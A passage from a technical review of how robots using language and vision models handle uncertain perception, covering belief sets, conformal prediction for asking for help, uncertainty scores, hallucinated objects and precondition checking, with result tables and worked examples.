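| Task difficulty | VLM writes the plan | VLM gives true-or-false facts | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
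| Hard | 33.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% |

RoVLaP also called its planner less often, about twice per task on average, compared with between 4.4 and 10.3 times for the system with true-or-false facts. A better first plan explains only part of RoVLaP's advantage. On simple tasks, its first plan was valid in 66.7% of cases, against 40.0% for the system with true-or-false facts. The two systems tied at 50.0% on medium tasks and 22.2% on hard tasks, so most of the gain on those tasks probably came from updating the belief and replanning.

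The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the test was probably small. The percentages fit 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard trials. If there were nine hard trials, 66.7% would mean six successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 93%. The comparison also leaves out the kinds of task on which the conformant planner sometimes hung. Azran and his colleagues excluded these for all three systems, regardless of success, but a hung planner would still be a failure in a household robot. The simulator also drew labelled boxes around the relevant objects in view, so the VLM didn't have to find them.

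### Blocks and groceries

Azran and Keren's later experiments are larger and better isolate the effect of the belief set. Each method had to produce a plan from the same GPT-4.1 readings of a single image, corrected by Platt scaling. A plan succeeded if it reached the goal from the true state. The ranges below are 95% intervals.

| Planning from | Blocks world (1,200 tasks) | Groceries (600 tasks) |
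|---|---|---|
| The likeliest state | 16.7% (14.4–18.8) | 70.7% (67.2–73.8) |
| A set with doubtful facts left open | 16.8% (14.7–19.1) | 73.3% (69.8–76.8) |
| A minimal belief set | 32.6% (30.1–35.3) | 80.0% (76.7–83.0) |

When given the true state, the planner solved all the block tasks but only 95.0% of the grocery tasks. On the grocery tasks, using the belief set therefore closed 9.3 points of the 24.3-percentage-point gap between planning from the most likely state and planning from the true state.

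The gain depends heavily on the rules that remove impossible states. Azran and Keren repeated the test with a weaker set of rules, keeping only groups with no facts in common. Success fell to 16.2% in the blocks world, slightly below the rate for planning from the most likely state, and to 73.2% in the grocery task. The rules alone weren't enough, since the method that left doubtful facts open also had the full rules, and the belief set still beat it in a matched comparison by 15.7 points with blocks and 5.2 with groceries. Computing the exact total for the division changed success by at most 0.7 points.

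Planning for more states can also spoil a plan that would have worked. With θ fixed at 0.50, planning over the belief set failed on 2.5% of the block tasks and 1.4% of the grocery tasks that planning from the most likely state had solved. However, it solved 5.7% of the block tasks and 21.2% of the grocery tasks on which planning from the most likely state had failed.

A later run repeated the experiment with five open-weight models.

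| Model | Blocks, likeliest state | Blocks, belief set | Groceries, likeliest state | Groceries, belief set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 32.4% | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35.0% | 84.1% | 66.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 18.3% | 37.8% | 31.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.3% | 55.4% | 33.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 17.6% | 32.2% | 11.5% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.8% | 42.8% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

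The belief set helped most when the readings were poor but still informative. The two smallest Gemma models gave such vague readings of the grocery scenes that planning for more states did not improve the results.

GPT-4.1's result with blocks is puzzling. In a separate test, its most likely state matched the true state in 79% of the images. The planner solved every task from the true state, so plans from GPT-4.1's most likely state should have worked at least 79% of the time, but only 16.7% did. The other models show much smaller gaps. Gemma 4 31B, for example, had the whole state right in 31% of images and planned successfully from it in 35.0% of tasks. Something other than the choice of state may have lowered GPT-4.1's success rate. The methods can still be compared because they used the same readings, but 32.6% is a poor guide to what belief sets can achieve when perception is good.

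Azran and Keren also ran a smaller study with hidden objects, using 115 ALFWorld tasks. They made between two and six hidden features of each task, such as an object's location, completely uncertain. Planning from the likeliest state succeeded in 72.2% of tasks and planning from the belief set in 93.0%, a difference of 20.9 points with an interval of 13.9 to 28.7. When they revealed one hidden feature, chosen at random, and let each method replan, success rose to 80.0% and 96.5%. Leaving doubtful facts open did almost as well as using the belief set, with 90.4% success before the reveal and 93.0% after, and took less than half the planning time.

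### When several facts are wrong together

All these beliefs are computed by multiplying confidences, as if errors were independent. Suppose glare affects two facts, each with a confidence of 0.80, so that the readings are either both right or both wrong. Multiplication gives a probability of 0.64 to both facts being true, 0.16 to each case where only one is true, and 0.04 to both being false. A belief set with θ = 0.90 contains the first three states, whose calculated probabilities total 0.96. But the two mixed states never occur, and both facts are false 20% of the time, so the set contains the true state only 80% of the time.

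Azran and Keren measured this effect by taking GPT-4.1's real confidences and adding a simulated event, comparable to bad lighting, that reversed the confidences for a whole group of facts at once. The event occurred in up to 50% of cases. For θ = 0.90, the probability claimed for the set differed from its probability under the correlated model by at most 4.4 points. The main drawback was that the sets grew to as much as 4.6 times the size they would have needed if the calculation had accounted for the correlation.

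In the grocery task with a 50% chance of the event, the set contained the true state in 86.8% of cases, while the most likely state was correct in 3.8%. The test is easier than a real kitchen because it gave the belief calculation the correct average confidence for every fact, with the chance of bad lighting already included. A VLM affected by glare may instead assign 0.97 confidence to several false facts, and the resulting belief set would stay small and omit the true state.

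### Why 90% of the belief is not 90% coverage

A belief set's mass, which is its total probability, can differ from its coverage, the rate at which the set contains the true state. At θ = 0.90, Azran and Keren's grocery sets had an average mass of 91% but a coverage of 78%. The gap was smaller in ALFWorld (91% and 86%) and in the blocks world (96% and 93%). In the later run, with a newly fitted correction, GPT-4.1's mass and coverage differed by at most 11 percentage points for θ between 0.90 and 0.99. Weaker models did worse, and Gemma 4 E2B's coverage in the blocks world was 44% at θ = 0.90.

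Coverage also differs from task success, because a plan can work even when the state it is based on is partly wrong. In the grocery task, GPT-4.1's most likely state was right in every detail in only 28% of images, yet plans based on it worked in 70.7% of tasks. For example, a mistake about an apple doesn't make a plan to move the eggs fail if the robot never touches the apple.

The RoVLaP paper proves that the set must contain the true state if the distances between belief and truth for each fact add up to less than θ. A true fact counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If the kitchen's top shelf is really blocked and the other two facts are true, the distances are 0.60, 0.05 and 0.10. They add up to 0.75, so the guarantee holds for θ = 0.90. The condition becomes hard to meet in larger scenes. With 120 facts, the sum is already 1.2 even if the belief assigns 0.99 to the correct value of each.

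The paper also proves that enough looks will eventually satisfy this condition, provided that every reading of a visible fact favours the truth by at least a margin γ. If each fact is visible in at least a fraction ρ of the looks, the required number T satisfies

T > (ln n − ln θ) / (ρ · ln((1 + γ) / (1 − γ)))

where n is the number of facts and every belief starts at 0.50. For 120 facts, θ = 0.90, γ = 0.20 and facts visible in half of the looks, 25 looks are enough. The scene must not change in the meantime. The paper calls this requirement on the VLM weak calibration, but it is demanding. If every reading of a visible fact favours the truth, simply accepting the likelier answer would also be right every time. A VLM that mistakes a nearby book for one in the gripper breaks the condition, and repeated looks from the same angle could then make the belief more confidently wrong.

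### Planning to look

A conformant plan handles uncertainty by using actions that work whichever possible state is the real one. RoVLaP learns from whatever its camera happens to see, but it doesn't plan actions to gather information. The most complete way to plan such actions is to treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which a planner can weigh the effort of looking against the value of the information. In *Tru-POMDP* (2025), a language model proposes hypotheses about the scene and the user's wishes, new observations update their probabilities, and the planner searches over the resulting belief. This takes a lot of computation, and the tests in simulated kitchens allowed up to 600 seconds of planning. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) defines a goal as facts that must hold with a chosen probability, but its implementation reduces every reading to true or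 false.

*Seeing is Believing* plans observations with much less computation by not using probabilities. It treats each fact as known to be true, known to be false, or unknown. The software stores this as two ordinary true-or-false facts, "known true" and "known false", and a fact is unknown when neither holds. A classical planner can then treat knowledge as a goal, such as knowing that a drawer is empty.

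Looking is hard for a classical planner to handle because the result isn't known in advance. The system therefore splits each look into two actions, one that finds the fact true and one that finds it false, and lets the planner pick the more convenient one. When the task is to clear a drawer whose contents are unknown, the plan assumes that the robot will open the drawer and find it empty. If the robot finds a block inside, the system updates its belief and makes a new plan to move the block to the bin.

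Zhao, McClinton and colleagues tested this system in environments built from real photographs, with GPT-4o and ten runs per task. It cleared drawers in 80% of runs and found empty boxes by weighing them in 70%. The best alternative, in which a VLM described the scene and a language model planned from the description, succeeded in 10% and 0%. When everything was in plain view, both systems succeeded in every run, but the first took the shortest route, without needless looks, while the alternative took extra steps.

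The method assumes that every observation is correct. Once a fact is known, it never becomes unknown again, and only an action that changes the scene can change its value. If the VLM labels the kitchen's top shelf "unknown", the robot can plan a look from another angle. But if the VLM labels the shelf "clear", the system stores that label as certain without recording the 0.60 behind it, and nothing prompts the planner to check the shelf again.

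## Deciding whether to act, look again or ask for help

A conformant planner can plan for several possible scenes because its input is a list of formal states. A language-model planner instead reads text, usually a scene description and an instruction, and writes the next step. It can take uncertainty about the scene into account only if the text conveys it. Otherwise, a separate component has to decide whether the robot should carry out the step, look again or ask a person.

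### Writing the doubt into the prompt

The simplest way to tell such a planner about uncertainty is to add a confidence score to each item in the description, so that "The top shelf is clear" becomes "Top shelf: clear, confidence 0.60". *Reliability-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Sobczak, Kelesoglu and Domańska, 2026) uses a fuller version, in which each detected object comes with a confidence score, a rating of how reliable its listed attributes are, and a measure of uncertainty about its position. The language model combines these into a reliability score for each object that might match the request. The abstract reports, without giving figures, that decisions were substantially more robust under medium and high uncertainty than with a language model that ignored reliability, and that overconfidence caused fewer unsafe actions.

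This needs no change to the planner, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use the numbers. A language model can receive "0.60" and still choose the top shelf because the reach is shorter. Similarly, the navigation models in VLAN named an obstacle correctly and then failed the route. A rule outside the model can set a firmer limit.

### One option or several

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a rule in a system called KnowNo, which builds a conformal prediction set from the robot's possible next steps. In the paper's main example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

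1. The language model reads the scene description and the instruction, and writes four different next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model has to pick a letter, and the software reads the probability of each one.
3. Every option whose probability reaches a calibrated threshold goes into the prediction set.
4. If the set has one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the options to a person, who picks one or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

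With a threshold of 0.30, the robot would ask a question if the probabilities were 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, but would go ahead with the plastic bowl if they were 0.80 and 0.12. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences matters because a sentence's probability falls as it gets longer, so a long correct step could score below a short wrong one.

Ren and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 400 scenarios labeled with the right answers. They wanted to be 99% sure that the threshold from this particular calibration set would reach the target coverage. With 400 examples, being that sure of at least 85% coverage means aiming for about 89%.

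Longer tasks need a further correction because each step adds another chance of error. KnowNo gives each calibration task one score, based on the lowest probability the language model assigned to any correct step. A threshold computed from these scores accounts for the chance of error across the whole sequence.

In tests on real robots, the researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options until their combined raw probability reaches a chosen total. They tuned that total in simulation so that the rule would match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

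| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

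KnowNo met its targets for correct plans, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. The tests used many ambiguous requests and hidden preferences, so a robot in an ordinary home might need to ask less often.

A robot asks for help more often when its language model is worse. GPT-3.5 favoured the answers labelled D and E regardless of their content. In a test without the physical robot, it asked for help in 86% of the kitchen scenarios, but its plans were correct 87% of the time.

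### What the guarantee takes as given

Ren and colleagues state that KnowNo's guarantee assumes the text fully describes the objects in the environment, the robot can carry out the chosen step, and the person answers faithfully. In the kitchen experiments, plans were correct in 87% of trials but the robot completed the task in only 76%, which shows how much can go wrong outside the guarantee.

An error in the description can also keep the robot from asking a question when it should. Suppose the user wants the blue bowl, but the detector misses it behind a cereal box and reports only a white one. Because the planner's input lists only one bowl, the instruction seems unambiguous, the prediction set has one option and the robot picks up the white bowl. A shelf wrongly listed as clear can cause the same problem.

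Engineers could account for some of these errors by calibrating on descriptions produced by the robot's own perception and marking the action that was right in the real room. Coverage would then include perception errors, as long as future scenes resembled the calibration scenes. But the planner still couldn't distinguish a false "clear" from a true one, so it would have to keep extra options in both cases. The robot would then ask people about shelves it could have checked itself. Ren and colleagues leave the uncertainty of the perception model to future work.

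### Asking fewer unnecessary questions

Later systems mostly kept the text description and tried to improve the planner's judgement. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) built a library of 400 tasks. For each task, they gave a language model the valid options and had it explain why they were valid. Given a new task, the planner retrieves the three most similar examples and reasons the same way about its own options before computing the probabilities for conformal prediction.

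A test with GPT-4 Turbo compared the new method with KnowNo on 200 kitchen tasks that included safety hazards, with a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo asked for help on 51.3% of the unambiguous tasks, and the new method on 6.4%. With the new method, the overall help rate fell from 77.5% to 63.0%, and the success rate rose from 84.5% to 87.5%. When the robot acted without asking, it was wrong 35.3% of the time with KnowNo and 21.6% with the new method. A target of 85% for all tasks is therefore a poor guide to how often the robot is right when it doesn't ask.

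The same planner did even better when it just listed the valid options, with 96.5% success and no needless questions. That version has no statistical guarantee, so having the guarantee meant worse performance here. Liang and colleagues also warn that their method is risky in safety-critical systems because it can't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. A low probability could come from a vague instruction or an unfamiliar task, and the robot would respond the same way to both.

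Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, separate some of these causes in a system called CURE. It estimates whether the instruction is ambiguous (A), how unfamiliar the task is (F), and the probability p that the plan will succeed. With the weights used in the experiments, the combined uncertainty is

U = 1 − (1 − 0.6A) · p + 30F

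If F is close to zero because the task is familiar, and p is 0.90, a clear instruction gives 0.10 and an ambiguous one gives 0.64. The system measures unfamiliarity by training one neural network on known tasks to copy the outputs of another network, whose random weights stay fixed. A large copying error on a new task suggests that it is unlike the known ones.

In the kitchen scenarios, the scores from the best version of CURE had a rank correlation of 0.466 with actual success, compared with 0.336 for KnowNo. A plain yes-no judgement of whether the instruction was ambiguous reached 0.433, so recognising ambiguity probably accounts for most of the gain. On tabletop tasks, Yin and colleagues measured how well each score identified the tasks where help would raise the success rate. CURE scored 0.732 and KnowNo 0.351. In both comparisons, they used only the probability of KnowNo's best option,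 leaving out its prediction sets and their guarantee.

CURE's scores aren't calibrated to success rates, and the system needs training on the kind of task it will face. Combining its three estimates into one number also discards the information needed to choose between asking a question, when the instruction is ambiguous, and changing the plan, when it is likely to fail. All three estimates come from a text encoding of the instruction, the scene description and the plan, so they don't reflect uncertainty about objects the description leaves out.

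*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes the planner itself, a small language model called Gemma3-1B, with a penalty for prediction sets that contain the right action along with others. The penalty is roughly the amount by which the probability of the strongest wrong action exceeds a threshold δ, and it applies only when the right action is also above δ. For example, if δ is 0.30, the right action has probability 0.55 and the strongest wrong action has 0.35, the penalty is about 0.05. If the right action is below δ, the ordinary training loss first pushes its probability up.

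At a target of 95%, the model asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it had needed help at every step, so ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction. The share of missions it finished without help rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. In a smaller grid with different objects, it asked for help at 6.0% of steps, compared with 11.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. These tests used grid worlds in which the software correctly listed every object and its position, information that a robot in a real kitchen would not be given.

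### Separate scores for the picture and the plan

*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, by Neel Bhatt, Yunhao Yang and colleagues, adds a score for perception, which the text-only systems leave out. It scores the plan separately, and a low perception score makes the robot look again. In the main tests, which were on driving, the model LLaVA-1.5-7B took a road scene as input and wrote a short plan, such as waiting for a green light and then turning right.

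To score perception, a classifier attached to the model's vision encoder gives each possible label a confidence. The researchers ran it on 3,000 objects in 542 simulated road images and recorded 1 minus the confidence of the true label for each object. If v₂ is the second-highest confidence for a new object, its perception score is

u_p = ∫₀^(1 − v₂) f(x) dx

where f is the density of the recorded values. The integral is the share of those values below 1 − v₂. For an object with mug at 0.55, bowl at 0.35 and can at 0.10, the limit is 0.65. If 88% of the recorded values are below 0.65, the score is 0.88. The idea is that a threshold at this point would leave only "mug" in the prediction set, and that sets built with this threshold contain the right label 88% of the time. The paper calls this an uncertainty score, although a higher value means less uncertainty.

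When the score is below a limit, set at 0.70 in the main tests, the robot turns its camera, switches to another camera or waits briefly, then takes a new picture. It repeats this until the score passes the limit, and the model writes a plan only after that.

The plan score begins with a question to the same model about whether its plan follows the rules. If c is the probability of "Yes", the score is

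u_d = ∫₀^c g(x) dx

where g is the density of 1 − c over a set of calibration plans. The system discards plans with c below 0.50, and in the tests it carried out a plan only if u_d was at least 0.70.

A model checker, a program that tests whether a formal description of behaviour can break a rule, selects the calibration plans, so people don't have to label them. The software splits each written plan into phrases and turns it into a chain of states. The first state contains the objects detected in the image, each later state contains one phrase, and a final state marks the end. The checker then tests the chain against ten driving rules, such as □(pedestrian → wait), which means that the vehicle must wait whenever there is a pedestrian.

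The check uses detected objects as the initial state, so its verdict depends on what the detector found. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the initial state contains none, and a plan to drive on passes the check. The check is also too slow to run on every plan, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of facts in the rules. Bhatt and colleagues therefore run it in advance, and on the road the robot relies on the model's own "Yes", converted through the calibration curve.

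That conversion has a gap because the published formula keeps only the plans that passed. As a result, u_d measures how the model's confidence compares with its confidence in sound plans, but doesn't account for how confident the model is in bad ones. If every sound calibration plan had a "Yes" probability above 0.90, any new plan with at least 0.50 would score 1.00, whether it was sound or not. As printed, the formula also admits plans that satisfy at least one rule, although the stated aim is to satisfy all of them.

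The results below are averages over 50 scenes from a ground robot and a set of real driving images. Fine-tuning used only simulated images and plans that satisfied every rule.

| System | Perception score | Plan score | Probability of following the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one look | 0.842 | 0.279 | not given |
| Original model, repeated looks | 0.936 | 0.306 | 0.316 |
| Fine-tuned on all images, repeated looks | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
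| Fine-tuned on clear images only, repeated looks | 0.936 | 0.955 | 0.959 |

Looking again improved perception but barely improved the plans. The original model still had less than a one-in-three chance of following the rules, and almost all of the improvement in the plans came from fine-tuning. Removing images with low perception scores from the training data added another 2.6 percentage points and reduced the standard deviation from 0.048 to 0.025. This supports keeping the two scores separate, because a single low score wouldn't have shown that taking more pictures was the wrong fix.

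The average plan scores were close to the measured probabilities, so the score was informative in this test despite the gap in its formula. Four of the best model's 50 plans broke a rule, and all four scored below 0.70, so the paper reports that a limit at that score cut violations from 8% to 0%. It doesn't report how many of the 46 sound plans the limit also blocked. Even if it blocked none, zero violations in 46 plans would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6%.

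### Does the perception score guarantee anything?

Bhatt and colleagues define the perception score as a lower bound on the probability of identifying everything in the image correctly. Conformal prediction doesn't support that claim, because its proof requires the engineer to fix the error level before the new image arrives and let the size of the prediction set vary from image to image. Bhatt and colleagues instead fix the size at one label and calculate the error level from each new image.

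A yes-no question about a shelf has only two possible answers, so the second-highest confidence is 1 minus the highest. The formula then simplifies to the share of calibration answers that were right, plus the share that were wrong and less confident than the new answer.

Suppose there are 100 calibration answers. Fifty have a confidence close to 1.00, and all of them are right. The other 50 have confidences spread between 0.55 and 0.65, and 30 of them are right. The model then assigns a confidence of 0.60 to the answer that the top shelf is clear. Eighty calibration answers were right, and ten of the 20 wrong ones were less confident than 0.60, so the score is 0.90. But only about 60% of answers at that confidence are right. The model is well calibrated and the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, so the error comes entirely from choosing the level afterwards.

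The score in this example cannot fall below 0.80, the model's overall accuracy. A robot with a limit of 0.70 would therefore never look again, even when its answer was close to a guess. With more than two labels, the score can fall below the accuracy, but the level still depends on the image.

The driving tests don't contradict the claimed bound. In simulation, raising both limits from 0.70 to 0.90 increased the accuracy of object labels from 84.2% to 94.7% and the number of extra looks per scene from 1.2 to 3.6. These figures are weak evidence because they would fit as few as 19 objects and 17 scenes. They are also averages, while the claim is about each image. The derivation covers only one object, but the definition covers every object in the image, and getting all of them right is harder.

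Results from simulated images may also not hold for real ones. Bhatt and colleagues found that the model's confidence in its correct answers was distributed similarly on both kinds of image. Their comparison left out wrong answers, which could be more common or given with higher confidence on real roads.

A sounder rule would fix the confidence level in advance, at 95% for example, and have the robot look again whenever the prediction set contained more than one label. KnowNo uses the same rule, but the robot asks a question instead of moving the camera. Looking again would still need care, because a robot that keeps looking until it gets a single label is choosing which image to trust based on the result.

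Suppose that on each look at a badly lit shelf, the prediction set contains only the right answer 10% of the time, only the wrong answer 5% of the time and both answers 85% of the time, which gives each picture 95% coverage. If the looks are independent and the robot stops at the first single answer, that answer is wrong one time in three (0.05 / 0.15). Engineers can avoid this by calibrating on whole series of looks that stop by the same rule the robot uses, much as KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences of steps. They can also limit the number of looks and combine the readings, so that the answer doesn't depend on the last picture alone.

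### How the error rates add up

Even with valid guarantees for both perception and planning, the combined guarantee is weaker than either. Suppose the scene description is right at least 95% of the time, and the planner's set contains the right action at least 90% of the time when it works from an accurate description. In 100 tasks, perception may fail in five and planning in ten. If those are different tasks, 15 fail:

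P(both right) ≥ 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85

If perception succeeds on 95% of tasks and the planner on 90%, both would succeed on 85.5% if their errors were independent, and on 90% if every perception failure fell on a task where the planner also failed. An engineer who doesn't know how the errors are related can promise only 85%, which is the rate when the two never fail on the same task. This bound leaves out failures of the arm. If those affected another 11% of tasks, as the gap between correct plans and completed tasks in KnowNo's kitchen suggests, the bound would drop to 74%.

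An engineer who wants 90% overall has to divide a 10% error allowance between perception and the planner. An equal split requires 95% from each. Since taking another picture is usually easier than interrupting a person, it may make sense to require 98% from perception and 92% from the planner. Compared with the equal split, this leads to larger sets of labels and more looks, but smaller sets of actions and fewer questions.

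Calibrating the whole system against completed tasks would avoid adding up the errors and could give a better estimate. But a single score wouldn't show whether the robot needed a clearer view or a clearer instruction.

### What a look can settle, and what only a person can

A second look helps when the first picture missed evidence that is in the room. If a bag hides the back of the fridge's top shelf, a picture from the other side can show the jar. Asking the person who gave the instruction may not help, because they may be in another room and not know what is in the fridge.

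When two bowls are in plain view and the robot doesn't know which one the user meant, another camera angle won't settle the question. More pictures could even mislead, because they could raise the confidence of the labels, which might be mistaken for progress in choosing between the bowls. Bhatt and colleagues give a related case in which the image is clear but the instruction mentions a traffic light that isn't there, so the perception score is high but the plan score is low. Their system withholds a plan with a low score, and a robot that could talk would have a good reason to ask what the user meant.

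Researchers don't always distinguish these cases. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) find in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* that earlier studies defined these three terms in contradictory ways, which makes their results hard to compare. A reported fall in "uncertainty" could mean that the robot saw better or that it understood the request better.

A robot can often find the source of its uncertainty by giving the planner each likely version of the scene in turn. Suppose the milk could go on either shelf and the top one may be blocked. If the planner chooses the bottom shelf in both versions, the uncertainty doesn't affect the action and the robot can proceed. If it chooses the top shelf when that shelf is clear and the bottom one when it isn't, the robot should look again. If it can't choose even in the version where both shelves are clear, the choice depends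 on what the user wants, and the robot should ask.

When both kinds of doubt are present, it is usually better for the robot to look first. If it finds that the top shelf is full, only one place is left for the milk and it doesn't need to ask. Looking can also reveal a second bowl, which means the robot has to ask after all. If the same doubt remains after several views, the robot has to move the bag or ask someone to check the shelf.

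## Checking a subgoal against the scene before acting

A robot looks again or asks for help only when some part of the system detects uncertainty. But a language model can propose, with high confidence, loading a dishwasher in a kitchen that doesn't have one. A consistency checker compares the proposed subgoal with evidence about the scene, so it can stop such a step even when the planner is confident.

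### When the task and the scene disagree

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested how often language models name things that aren't there. Each model received a household task and a text list of the objects in the scene and their possible states. It had to turn the task into formal goals, such as having the soap inside the washing machine and the machine switched on. The researchers then changed either the task or the list so that the two no longer matched, producing 2,574 test prompts in two simulators.

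The table covers four of the 12 models in VirtualHome, one of the simulators. It gives the share of absent objects that still appeared in each model's goals. In the synonym test, an error means the model used the old name instead of the one on the list.

| Change | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task mentions an irrelevant object that isn't in the scene | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 72.7% |
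| List omits an object the task needs | 31.1% | 45.5% | 8.3% | 47.6% |
| List uses synonyms, such as "pail" for "bucket" | 27.0% | 36.6% | 7.2% | 17.1% |
| List comes from an unrelated scene | 60.9% | 40.1% | 20.1% | 70.7% |

Models made far fewer errors when the task and list matched. For GPT-4o, 1.0% of the objects it named were missing from the original lists, compared with 36.8% when the list came from an unrelated scene. The other simulator, BEHAVIOR, uses instructions that spell out simple pick-and-place steps. When its tasks were paired with unrelated scenes, GPT-4o named 9.9% of the absent objects, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash named none.

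More reasoning didn't always help. With unrelated scenes in VirtualHome, Gemini 2.5 Flash named 61.9% of the absent objects with its thinking mode on and 47.1% with it off. Two smaller reasoning models wrote in their reasoning that the list had no washing machine, then treated the task as implying one.

Invented states were rarer. With unrelated scenes, only 1.4% of the states GPT-4o named were invalid, and the highest rate in VirtualHome was 15.0%, for Gemma 2 9B. But Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test tasks that conflicted with an object's state, so these rates don't show that a planner would notice a closed fridge door.

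Some of the counted errors are harmless. One task was to put books on a shelf without bumping into a printer, but the scene had no printer. The model wrote a goal of not touching the printer, which counted as an error.

A checker has to test more than whether an object exists. A simple program could catch invented objects by looking up each name in the list, but it would miss cases where the model misuses a listed object. When a task required a washing machine and the bathroom had only a shower, one model set the goal of turning on the shower, when it should have made no plan. Among Claude 3.5 Sonnet's outputs without invented objects, 66.4% gave no plan when the scene was unrelated to the task, but only 5.7% did when a needed object was missing. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 73.7% and 20.0%. Newer models may do better.

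### What a subgoal takes for granted

The checker first lists the subgoal's preconditions, which cover whether objects exist, what state they are in, where they are, and what the arm can reach. For example, "Put the milk on the top shelf" requires that the carton and the shelf exist, the fridge door is open, the milk is in the gripper, and the arm can reach a free spot on the shelf.

A symbolic planner has a list of preconditions for each action, written by engineers. For a step written in plain language, the software can look up the preconditions of the matching skill or have a language model list them. Either list can be incomplete, and the checker won't test a condition that isn't on it.

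In *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models* (Ahmad, Ismail and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to put a peg in a hole blocked by a black cube. The skill for placing objects didn't require the hole to be empty, so the plan ignored the cube. A VLM looking at the scene proposed the missing condition, and the planner added a step to remove the cube.

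Each condition then needs relevant evidence. The gap between the gripper's fingers can show whether it is holding something, joint positions can help show whether a shelf is within reach, and a depth image can reveal an obstacle. The evidence shouldn't come from the description the planner used, and it should be newer than the last action that could have changed the condition. If there is no evidence, the checker should record that instead of guessing. If two sensors disagree, it needs a rule for weighing their readings.

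A small test by Chakraborty and colleagues suggests that adding a second kind of input can make VLMs less likely to name absent objects. They gave three VLMs tasks that mentioned an absent object, and showed them the scene as an image, a text list or both. Qwen-VL 7B named 31.8% of the absent objects with the image, 30.3% with the text and 24.4% with both. The other two models also did best with both. The researchers credit cross-modal verification, but the test doesn't show that the models compared the two inputs.

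### Combining the answers

Suppose the evidence gives a probability of 0.90 that the milk is in the gripper, 0.95 that the door is open and 0.80 that the top shelf is clear. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three conditions hold is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.684

Without assuming independence, the checker can count only on the lower bound:

P(all three hold) ≥ 1 − (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.20) = 0.65

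The true value can't be higher than 0.80 either, because the three conditions can't all hold more often than the least likely one does. Averaging the probabilities would give 0.883, which is above that limit. An average lets strong evidence that the door is open make up for weak evidence that the shelf has room for the milk, even though the subgoal requires both.

The product and the bound both assume calibrated probabilities. Both also fall as conditions are added. Ten conditions at 0.95 each give a product of about 0.60 and a lower bound of 0.50, so including conditions the subgoal doesn't need will make the robot stop more often.

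### How sure the robot should be

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let P be the probability that all the preconditions hold, C_e the cost of carrying out a subgoal when they don't, and C_w the cost of blocking it when they do. If the robot acts, its expected cost is (1 − P) × C_e. If it blocks the subgoal, the expected cost is P × C_w. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − P) × C_e < P × C_w

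which rearranges to

P > C_e / (C_e + C_w)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the robot should act when P is above 0.50. If breaking a jar is nine times as bad as stopping needlessly, the threshold is 0.90, and the robot should not act on the milk yet. If it is twice as bad, the threshold is 0.667. The product of 0.684 is above that threshold but the lower bound of 0.65 is below it, so the decision depends on whether the errors are independent.

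The formula assumes that a correct decision incurs no loss and that the robot must either act or block. Often it is better to look again. Suppose C_e is 2, C_w is 1 and the errors are independent. Acting immediately has an expected loss of 0.316 × 2, or 0.632. If the robot first checks the shelf with a perfectly reliable look, it has a 20% chance of finding the shelf blocked and avoiding a loss of 2. The look therefore saves 0.40 on average, and is worthwhile if looking incurs a smaller loss than that. A perfect check of the gripper would save 0.20, and one of the door 0.10. The robot should start with the shelf, unless looking there incurs a much larger loss than the other checks.

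### Returning a reason

When the checker blocks a subgoal, it needs to send the planner the condition that failed and the evidence for the failure. *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot about to put a mug in a coffee machine that already contains a cup. Given the occupied machine as the reason for the block, a language model writes a repair in which the robot puts the mug on the counter, moves the cup out of the machine, and then picks up the mug again. If the planner received only a notice that the step was blocked, it might propose the same step again.

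Chakraborty and colleagues measured how much the wording of the feedback matters. They repeated the unrelated-scene test. After each model's first answer, they sent either a general message that the answer was inconsistent with the scene or a message naming the absent objects. The table gives the share of absent objects that the models named.

| Model | No feedback | General message | Message naming the objects |
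|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.5% | 59.1% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.8% | 60.6% | 34.7% |
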